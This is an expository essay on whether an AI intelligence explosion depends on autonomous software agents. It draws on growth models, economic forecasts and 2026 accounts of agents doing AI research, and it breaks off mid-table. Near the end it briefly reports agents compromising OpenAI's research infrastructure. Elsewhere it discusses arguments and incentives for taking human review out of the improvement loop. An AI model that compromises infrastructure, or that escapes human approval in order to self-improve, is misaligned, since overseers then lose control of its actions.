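# Whether an AI singularity depends on mature software agents

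## What counts as an agent, a singularity and a prerequisite

A technological singularity is a hypothetical runaway rise in machine intelligence that begins once AI can help build better AI. Each improved system helps produce the next, and the gains compound until machines far exceed human ability. This process is called an "intelligence explosion"; "singularity" adds that the explosion goes very far. (Mathematicians use the word more strictly, for a quantity that passes every finite level before a fixed date, which an intelligence explosion need not do.) The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for such an explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

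A software agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and reacting to their results. Such programs could drive an intelligence explosion, with thousands of them doing AI research by writing code, running experiments and training their own successors. Whether an explosion requires them depends partly on how "agent", "singularity" and "prerequisite" are defined.

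### Software agents

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, repeat a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. They then offer what they call a weak notion of agency, which has four parts. An agent runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy). It perceives its surroundings and responds promptly when they change (reactivity). It takes the initiative in pursuit of goals (pro-activeness). It can also exchange messages with other agents and possibly with people (social ability).

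One example of a software agent is the "softbot", a software robot that works inside a computer's operating system. It acts by issuing ordinary commands, such as the one that moves a file, and senses by issuing others, such as the one that lists a folder's contents, and interpreting the output.

These conditions exclude some autonomous programs. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* gives the example of a program that watches for new email and displays an icon when some arrives. It is autonomous because it runs without supervision, but it is not an agent because it cannot adapt its behaviour to reach a goal. Some researchers reserve the word "agent" for systems that they describe in terms of belief, intention and obligation. This stricter definition can still admit very simple devices. Wooldridge and Jennings quote Yoav Shoham's observation that one can coherently treat a light switch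 as a very cooperative agent, which transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. The description is consistent but pointless, because we already have a simpler mechanical one. The weak notion of an agent is sufficient here, because nothing about the singularity depends on whether programs have beliefs.

Thirty years later, the disagreement persists. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions from 1995 to 2024 and find that all of them concern autonomy, but that there is no standard way to measure it. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two current company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's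 definition is about the delivered result, while Anthropic's is about what decides the next step. A program that called a language model in a fixed sequence might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

An agent today is usually a language model inside a harness. A language model is a neural network that, on its own, only takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the software around it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the harness's components as tools that the model can use, the context that goes into each call to the model, memory that outlasts a call, stored skills, and the code that coordinates the rest. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and "feeds the result back to the model" (Google Cloud, *What is an agent harness?*, 2026).

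Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a booking program shows the wrong date to customers in Japan. The model first outputs a request to search the code for the function that formats dates. The harness runs the search and puts the results into the model's next input. The model then requests one of the files, which shows that the function uses London time. Next, the model outputs a correction and a request to run the program's tests. Two tests fail, and the harness adds the error messages to the model's input. The model corrects a second file and runs the tests again. They pass, and it stops. Zhou and colleagues call this cycle the ReAct loop, after a method that interleaves reasoning with acting. A basic chatbot would have answered from the question and its training, and left a programmer to try the advice.

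The softbot of the 1990s ran the same loop, but with a different component picking the next command. It also follows that the same model can serve as a chatbot or an agent, depending on the harness, and that an agent can improve when either its model or its harness does.

An agent's maturity depends on how long, varied and open-ended the tasks are that it can reliably finish without human help. Maturity has no natural threshold, and agents can progress unevenly, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them separately on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much an agent can change in its surroundings), the complexity of their goals, and generality. A driverless taxi, for example, may carry passengers all day with nobody at the wheel but be useless for anything else. For the singularity, the relevant kind of maturity is the kind that would let an agent run research. The agent that corrected the dates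 is not mature in this sense, but an agent would be if it were told to "make the next model learn more from the same data" and came back in a month with a method that worked.

### Good's argument

The argument of 1965 is only two sentences long. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of those intellectual activities.
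3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good asks for a machine that surpasses people at everything, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A machine that designed machines superbly but wrote bad poetry would serve just as well. Good also says only that the machine "could" design better ones. He does not say whether it acts on its own, or who or what decides that a better machine is worth having, builds it and switches it on. A machine that produced blueprints on request, for engineers to build from, would satisfy the first three steps, and the fourth would follow for as long as the engineers kept asking.

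Other passages in the paper give mixed hints about whether the machine is an agent. Good writes that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which still describes a machine that answers people's questions. But he also considers a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", which sounds a good deal like something an agent would do. He guesses that the first ultraintelligent machine will be a vast artificial neural network with inputs and outputs that learns from reinforcement, much as a child does. That also sounds like an agent, but it is an engineering forecast, and his argument would hold even if the forecast were wrong.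 Until such a machine exists, he expects the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership.

Running a long project is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities must surpass them at that too. Good's machine would therefore be able to do the work of a mature agent, even if no one allowed it to. An explosion doesn't necessarily have to wait for such a machine, though, because the argument used only the machine's design skill. But if designing a better AI is itself a long project, full of failed experiments and changes of plan, then a machine that is good at design may have to be good at long projects as well. Whether one skill requires the other depends on how AI research works, so a definition can't settle it.

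Later writers sometimes settle the matter by definition all the same. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) mean by an intelligence explosion a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity, and agents do not come into it. Zhou and colleagues define the related idea of recursive self-improvement as something that an *agentic* system does: it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the new version both for its tasks and for further modifications. They describe one round of this with a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

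Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

Here Aₜ is the system (model and harness together) after t rounds. P produces a changed candidate, F tests it and attaches the feedback, and R decides what to keep. This definition makes agents a requirement for recursive self-improvement, which is reasonable in a survey of agents but doesn't help to answer whether they are in fact necessary. The formula still describes a loop if A doesn't have to be an agent. For example, engineers might propose the changes, an automatic test might score them, and a committee might choose among them. Improvement is recursive when each gain helps to produce the next, whether or not people take part.

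### Other routes

For Vinge, superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity", and it did not much matter what sort of mind had it. He listed four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
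- biological improvement of the human intellect

Only the first is an AI project in the ordinary sense. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. So far AI has advanced much faster than brain interfaces or biology, although a scientist who works all day with a good AI model is also an example of amplified human intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's 2012 list also includes agents that learn from experience as one path among several.

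Another route is brain emulation, which copies a brain into a computer neuron by neuron. Good had already estimated that a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a brain. Enhanced people would be a clear counterexample to the claim that a singularity needs software agents, provided that "singularity" covers all superhuman minds and not just AI. An emulated brain is a less clear counterexample, because a simulated person who makes plans and carries them out is a program that pursues goals. It therefore technically meets the definition of an agent, even if nobody developed it by improving today's agents.

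### Capability without autonomy

For AI itself, the claim that agents are necessary is doubtful if a system can be extremely capable and still do nothing until someone asks. Autonomy here means how far a system acts without a person choosing or approving each step. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades autonomy separately from capability in a framework called "Levels of AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

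The capability scale grades a system against human performance, either on a narrow task or across a wide range of them. An "emerging" system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. The higher levels compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system matches at least the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The autonomy scale describes how people and the system divide the work. It runs from no AI through AI as a tool, a consultant (with a substantial role, but only when someone calls on it), a collaborator, and an expert that leads while people give guidance. The highest level is AI as an agent, which is fully autonomous.

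In *Levels of AGI*, more capability "unlocks" more autonomy but does not impose it. Morris and colleagues write, "We may develop an AGI, but choose not to deploy it autonomously." They class AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, as superhuman at its narrow task, though it sets itself no tasks. The framework is more careful about this distinction than some rivals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates it highly for explicitly treating autonomy as a separate dimension rather than a condition of its capability levels. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anyone who uses that definition to argue that AGI will bring on a singularity has already assumed that AGI consists of agents.

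An agent's autonomy is also separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision and sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, adviser, approver or observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program with only a calculator can have a lot if it works through sums in the background all day.

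A designer can always give a system less autonomy than its capability would support, but a system given more will make mistakes with nobody there to catch them. Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to become practical only near the top of their capability scale. They also suspect that the higher levels of autonomy work well only if the system has certain abilities for managing itself, such as knowing when to ask for help. Maturity counts only what agents finish without help, so it measures capability at high autonomy. A laboratory could have a model able to do everything a mature agent does and still have engineers approve each step. An intelligence explosion that began there would have needed a mature agent's capability but not its autonomy.

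### Four possible relations

"Singularity depends on agents" could mean several things. Four possibilities cover most of what people have in mind, and each has its own test.

| Possible relation | Test |
|---|---|
| Agents are necessary | Is there no workable loop of AI improving AI without mature agents in it? |
| Agents are sufficient | Given mature agents and nothing else new, does AI progress run away? |
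| Agents only speed the process up | Without mature agents, does the same explosion come anyway, only later? |
| Agents and the explosion are both effects of better models | With the models held fixed, do better agents leave the pace of AI research unchanged? |

Agents could be necessary for the explosion but not sufficient, if research then stalls for lack of chips or data. They could also be sufficient but not necessary, if some other arrangement would have worked too. If agents only speed the process up, they are not necessary for the explosion to happen at all.

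A common cause is the easiest possibility to overlook. A barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. Better models make better agents. Suppose they also speed up AI research in other ways, such as by giving human researchers better ideas. Mature agents could then consistently appear shortly before an intelligence explosion without causing it. Improvement in both agents and research is no evidence against this, since a common cause would produce the same pattern. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed is more informative. If research then speeds up, the agents themselves are contributing to the speedup. The most likely result is probably a partial effect, which would leave room for both explanations.

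"Necessary" is also ambiguous. Agents are necessary in principle if every possible route to a singularity involves them, so one coherent counterexample is enough to refute that claim. They are necessary in practice if every route that real developers would take, given their budgets and competitors, involves them. A merchant ship can cross the Atlantic under sail, but a shipping company needs engines to match its rivals' prices and delivery dates. Most of the interesting disagreement is about necessity in practice, which thought experiments do little to settle.

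Vinge made an early argument of this practical kind. He held that each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted machine. Applied to agents, the argument is that developers who keep people in charge of each step will lose to those who do not. This is plausible, but it assumes that independence gives agents a large advantage, which is the point in dispute, and Vinge's essay does not measure that advantage.

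Whether mature agents are necessary in practice also depends on the deadline. If AI could reach far beyond human ability in five years with mature agents and in thirty without them, a company that wanted to get there first would need the agents. They would also be necessary for a five-year forecast to come true, but not for a singularity to happen eventually.

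## How far people in the loop limit its speed

The quantitative case for agents is that people slow the improvement loop. A laboratory that keeps engineers in the loop has to wait for them in every cycle, and their share of the work doesn't get faster, however good the AI becomes. Growth models allow a rough estimate of both effects.

### The growth equation

Most models of the loop start from one equation:

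dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and growth is singular, meaning that A passes every finite level before some fixed date.

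Solving the equation shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it.

| r | Length of successive doublings, if the first takes 24 months | Time until A passes every finite level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24, 34, 48 months, and so on | never |
| 1 | 24, 24, 24 months, and so on | never |
| 1.5 | 24, 17, 12 months, and so on | about 82 months |
| 2 | 24, 12, 6 months, and so on | 48 months |

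Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works on models of intelligence explosions expects capability to become infinite, since something would stop the process first. The modellers claim only that the curve could fit well for a long stretch, perhaps across many orders of magnitude.

The value of r depends on who does the research. In a standard model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, progress follows

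dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, only the last factor changes over time. Its exponent is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential and each doubling takes longer than the last.

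Now let AI do the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, A. So L = CA, and substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is now singular whenever λ is greater than β. For illustration, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. With human researchers, the exponent is 0.5 and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. With AI researchers, the exponent is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but with AI researchers, progress in research also enlarges the research workforce.

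A measures efficiency here, so this is strictly an explosion of AI labour, not of intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself smarter. The derivation holds computing power constant. Whether r exceeds 1 is an empirical question that bears on whether agents would be sufficient.

The same exponent could arise without mature agents, even though the step L = CA assumes that AI supplies all of the research labour. If AI tools multiplied each human researcher's output by a factor that kept rising in proportion to A, effective labour would also rise in proportion to A, and r would again be 1 + λ − β. So the argument that a singularity depends on mature agents must also assume that tools cannot go on multiplying people's work without limit. The waiting and the division of work could each impose such a limit.

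### Waiting for people

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in cycles. Someone or something designs a new version, trains it, tests it and puts it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time that one full cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether singular growth is possible. His argument goes as follows:

1. Each cycle adds a finite amount to capability.
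2. After any finite number of cycles, capability is therefore still finite, however large the gains were.
3. So capability can pass every finite level before a fixed date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before that date.
4. Infinitely many cycles fit in only if the generation times, added together, converge to a finite total. (Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.)
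5. The gains must also add up to more than any finite amount, because otherwise capability would level off.

Growth is singular if and only if both conditions hold. Cycles can keep getting shorter without producing a singularity. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many cycles have finished. Larger gains per cycle cannot make up for this. Ord gives the example of a loop with those cycle times that multiplies A by 2^A in every cycle, which grows extremely fast but not singularly. A loop whose nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability does reach a singularity, though after a very long time.

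Ord illustrates a convergent total with a simplified version of a model from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Suppose that AI does all the research needed to make computers faster. Whenever computing speed doubles, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 24 months, the second takes 12, the third 6, and so on:

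24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 48 months

In a simpler version of Solomonoff's calculation, speed becomes infinite after 48 months. Solomonoff himself assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and reasoned that it would halve every two once there was as much artificial research labour as human. His equations reach infinity in anywhere from under 5 to over 21 years, depending on how much money is spent on the machines. He did not take the infinity literally, remarking that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He settled on growth of at least a hundredfold over about 11 years.

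If people must review every new version before it may work on the next, and each cycle therefore takes at least a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months as before, and then one month each from then on. The total time no longer converges, so there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. After 48 months, capability is 64 times its starting level. But it is still doubling every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 in a year, and most people would call that an intelligence explosion.

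Ord does not apply his theorem to human review, so this step is an inference. It is fairly safe because the theorem depends only on how long the cycles take, whatever the cause.

Growth can be faster than steady doubling even if human review sets a minimum time for each cycle. If each monthly cycle adds the square of current capability, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in five months. Real gains may never grow like that, but a monthly review would not prevent it.

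Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, with or without people in the loop. He points out that some of the loops that improve AI take decades (replacing the current technology for printing chips), while others take months (finding a better way to train models) or seconds (improving a harness). Even a fully automated laboratory would therefore probably not achieve singular growth in the strict sense, so human review is probably not what prevents it.

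The slowdown from waiting for people depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. The next table assumes that each cycle improves capability by 10%.

| Machine time per cycle | People's time per cycle | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | none | 142-fold |
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 3.5-fold |
| 26 weeks | none | 1.21-fold |
| 26 weeks | 3 weeks | 1.19-fold |

Three weeks of meetings and checks would quadruple the length of a loop that otherwise takes one week, but would add little to a loop that spends half a year on training. There is therefore a strong case for taking people out of the fast loops. Ord expects the acceleration in the most likely explosion to come from this change, as AI cuts the generation time from human speed towards machine speed. Growth would speed up during that transition and then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate until it ran into other limits.

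However, the fastest loops can also improve AI the least. An agent that keeps rewriting its own harness might find some improvements, but Ord thinks it is very unlikely to take off while the underlying model stays the same. Loops that change the model are slower, and delays caused by people make up a smaller share of their time.

A laboratory could also hold reviews less often. If engineers reviewed a system's work only after a thousand cycles, their three weeks would add very little time to each cycle. But the system would run those cycles without approval, so it would have a good deal of autonomy. A mature agent could use that autonomy, and so could a much simpler program that tries variations and keeps whatever scores best.

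### The work that people keep

A review takes roughly the same time however much the AI has done. Other human work grows with the amount of research. If people choose every experiment, for example, then ten times as many experiments require ten times as many choices. The cost of this follows from a short formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a laboratory's project needs 100 days of human work, and AI does 80 of those days' work ten times as fast. The project now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, people would still need 20 days for the rest, so the speed-up could not exceed 5.

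| Share automated (f) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Making AI faster at the work it already does soon adds little. With 80% of the work automated, going from 10 to 100 times faster on that share raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Automating more of the work helps far more, which the growth equation did not account for. If people keep a fixed 20% of the work, tools can multiply research labour by at most 5. In that case r eventually falls back to its human value of 1 − β, and the laboratory gets a large one-off gain but no explosion.

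*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same point with an example from mathematics. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and "what hypothesis to test".

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put this into a more general model. They divide research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and total output depends mostly on whichever tasks are scarcest. A one-time increase in automation then raises the amount of research but, under their usual assumptions, does not change its long-run growth rate.

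The bottleneck formula is the most pessimistic case of this model, with an elasticity of zero. It assumes that every project needs human and machine work in fixed proportions. Real researchers have some room to trade one for the other. Someone with unlimited cheap experiments can choose among them less carefully and simply run more. With an elasticity of σ, the production function that Aghion and colleagues use implies a ceiling of

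(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, the ceilings in the last column of the table are squared. Automating 80% of the work then allows a 25-fold speed-up instead of a 5-fold one, and automating 99% allows 10,000-fold. These limits are still finite, but a loop could speed up enormously before reaching the second. So even if people do hold research back, we may not be able to infer much from that about how far AI could get.

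The share of work done by people can also shrink. Aghion and colleagues consider what happens if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks in every period. Suppose people do 20% of the work now and AI takes over half of what is left each year. Over three years, their share falls to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, and even with no substitution the ceiling rises from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. The number of researchers need not fall, since the same people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. In the long run, if the number of researchers is constant and λ equals 1, the growth rate of ideas is the growth rate of effective research labour due to this concentration, divided by β. If effective research labour grows by 10% a year and β is 0.5, ideas grow exponentially at 20% a year, even though people always do some of the tasks.

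Singular growth is harder to get. It generally requires AI to take over every task, and it also requires that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. There is an exception when the elasticity is exactly 1, because plentiful machine work can then always compensate for scarce human work. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which a singularity can occur with only half the tasks automated, both in research and in the production of goods. (Jones has since marked a wrong step in the published proof and linked to two replacements, one of them by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

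People impose a fixed limit on the speed of AI research only if their tasks are essential and AI stops taking those tasks over. Whether it stops depends on which tasks are automated last. These could plausibly be choosing what to investigate, interpreting results that no test can score, and keeping a project on course for months, which are close to the abilities that make an agent mature. To drive people's share of research towards zero, a laboratory would therefore have to automate what mature agents do. This is probably the best quantitative argument that agents are necessary in practice, but it does not settle whether one system must do all of these tasks or a collection of separate tools could.

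History offers some support for the idea that the range of automated tasks matters more than speed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, consider a case in which the American private business sector automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. They estimate that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have grown 87% less by 2023. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a procedure they themselves call heroic.

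In one projection, AI continues the general historical pattern and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones to disagreement over how much these "weak links" limit growth. In an optimistic reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the economists' fastest scenario, and attributes the disagreement to different views of how general-purpose AI will be. If one better model can take over many kinds of task at once, the weak links will not last long.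 In that case, mature agents and an explosion might well arrive together, because the same improvement in models would produce both.

These forecasts also cover the whole economy, including work such as building bridges and looking after children. AI research is narrower, and much of it happens on computers, so it may have fewer human bottlenecks. It still has other bottlenecks, such as the computing power needed for experiments.

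### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most direct attempt to compare tools with agents. It models the economy from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme scenarios with the same starting point. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI agents do whole jobs by themselves, at least as well as people, and can multiply.

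In slightly simplified notation, the two worlds produce goods and services according to

- Tool World: Y = K^α · (A · H)^(1−α)
- Agent World: Y = K^α · (A · (H + ωN))^(1−α)

Y is economic output, K is physical capital, and α is 0.35. H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers that one agent can replace. A now stands for the general level of technology, not for the capability of AI. It grows through research:

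dA/dt = c · R · A^φ

Here c is a constant and R is the research effort. The exponent φ starts at 0.45. Because this is less than 1, a constant research effort produces slower and slower percentage growth. The two worlds differ in where the effort comes from:

- Tool World: R = (1 + ψ_tool) × human researchers
- Agent World: R = human researchers + ψ_agent × AI researchers

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought and how many agents each unit of it can run. Hardware gets 15% cheaper every year until its price falls to 1% of the original. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also let the number of agents grow faster than the amount of hardware.

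Nobody knows the right values for most of this, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Workers that one agent replaces (ω) | 1 to 10 |
| Research output of one agent, relative to one person (ψ_agent) | 1 to 20 |
| Extra research output of a person with AI tools (ψ_tool) | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Agents per unit of computing hardware | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
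| Share of national income spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |

In most runs, the economy grows much faster in Agent World than in Tool World. Average growth is 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, which is barely above the 1.8% expected with no AI. The average gap is therefore 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median is 2.6. Its size depends most on the number of agents per unit of hardware, but hardware spending and the agents' research ability are also important. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster, by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The agents in these runs are inefficient and have little hardware, so their autonomy adds almost nothing.

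The report gives several figures for how much larger Agent World's economy is by 2045: "nearly four times" in the preface, both three times and 3.6 times in the summary, and 3.55 in the table of results. The table's figure is the most exact, but it is an average raised by a few extreme runs, in some of which Agent World's economy is larger by several orders of magnitude. Compounding the median growth rates over 20 years gives a more typical outcome of about 1.65 times as large.

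Sytsma also estimates the cost of delay, which Vinge did not do in his argument from competition. In the median run, enabling agents to start multiplying one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's national income. A company or country that believed this estimate would have a strong incentive not to wait for human review.

Sytsma also finds an apparent threshold in the share of researchers who are agents. Below a quarter, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. At 90% or more, it grows much faster by 2045, though the paper again gives inconsistent figures for the gap: over 15 percentage points a year in the introduction, 25 or more in the summary, and over 30 in the detailed results. All three describe growth near the end of the period, not the 20-year average. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits and that complete transformation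 leads to a different kind of growth.

If that were right, it would be bad news for any laboratory that hoped to keep people involved. But most of the threshold is simple arithmetic. Agents in this model add to human researchers and do not depend on them. If agents are 50% of all researchers, the total is twice the number of people. If they are 90%, it is ten times, and if they are 99%, it is a hundred times. So a high agent share is mainly a sign that there are a great many agents. Removing the last 10% of researchers, the human ones, would slightly reduce the research effort. (The share of agents also has a small direct effect on how hard ideas are to find, but Sytsma lets that effect go in either direction.)

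Most of the lead presumably comes from the number of agents doing ordinary jobs rather than from research. In the runs with a 90% agent share, the growth rate of technology ends the period at only 1.4 times its initial value, which is far too little to explain an extra 15 to 30 percentage points of economic growth.

The bigger problem is that much of the model's result is built into its assumptions. Sytsma acknowledges this, calling Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising" because human population growth limits Tool World by definition. The values of ψ_tool make that limit strict, since a researcher with AI tools can never produce more than 1.9 times as much as one without them, even in 2045. The bottleneck formula gives this ceiling if tools can never take over more than about 47% of research work. If they could take over 95%, the ceiling would be 20 times, which is also the most that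 Sytsma allows for an agent. A Tool World with that ceiling would still have a limited number of researchers, but it would look much less stagnant.

The two worlds also differ in capability as well as autonomy. Tool World has a variety of narrow systems, while Agent World has AI that equals or exceeds people at everything, so part of the 3.8 points must come from Agent World having better AI. The model does not include an intelligence explosion either, because ω and ψ_agent stay constant within each run. The agents grow in number and their research improves technology in general, but they never become more able.

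Sytsma also assumes that agents can replace people completely. If agents and people need each other instead, the number of people limits growth in Agent World as it does in Tool World, and he notes that studies of present-day AI tend to find this kind of dependence. To isolate the value of autonomy, a comparison would need to give both worlds the same AI model and computing power, and vary only how often a person has to choose or approve the next step.

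## What agents do in AI research now

The leading laboratories have not published a comparison like that. But in 2026 they published enough about how their own researchers use agents to see who does what at each step of the improvement loop.

### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that language models would learn faster from text without near-duplicate pages. Testing this idea takes six steps.

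| Step | In the example | Who mostly does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Decide that duplicates are worth a week's work and some computing power | People |
| Design the experiment | Pick the size of the test models, the strictness of the filter and the comparison | People, sometimes agents |
| Write the code | Write the filter and adapt the training program | Agents |
| Run it | Start the training runs, watch them and repair whatever crashes | Agents |
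| Read the results | Plot the scores and check that the gain is not just noise | Both |
| Decide what to keep | Use the filter in the next big training run, or drop it | People |

The table is simplified, but it fits the account in *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026. Agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

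Agents have gone furthest in writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Engineers now mostly describe what they want and review what comes back. An automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is impressive, because good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed the rest, so people still have good reason to read code. They are struggling to keep up, and Anthropic reports that human review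 has become a new bottleneck.

Running experiments involves a lot of repair work. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

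Agents do much less of the deciding than of the coding. OpenAI took the text produced by its researchers' agents and sorted it by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code, already the largest category in January, grew further, and technical help and the monitoring of runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text. This measure probably understates how much agents influence decisions, because a decision takes few words. For example, "Drop the filter" is three words, but the filter itself might be several hundred lines of code.

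People also decide when to stop training. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

### How long agents work without help

The best-known measure of what an agent can do by itself is its time horizon. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an agent. It then fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a time horizon of 12 hours completes about half of the tasks that take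 a person 12 hours, though the agent may need much less time.

Anthropic gives these values for its own models:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
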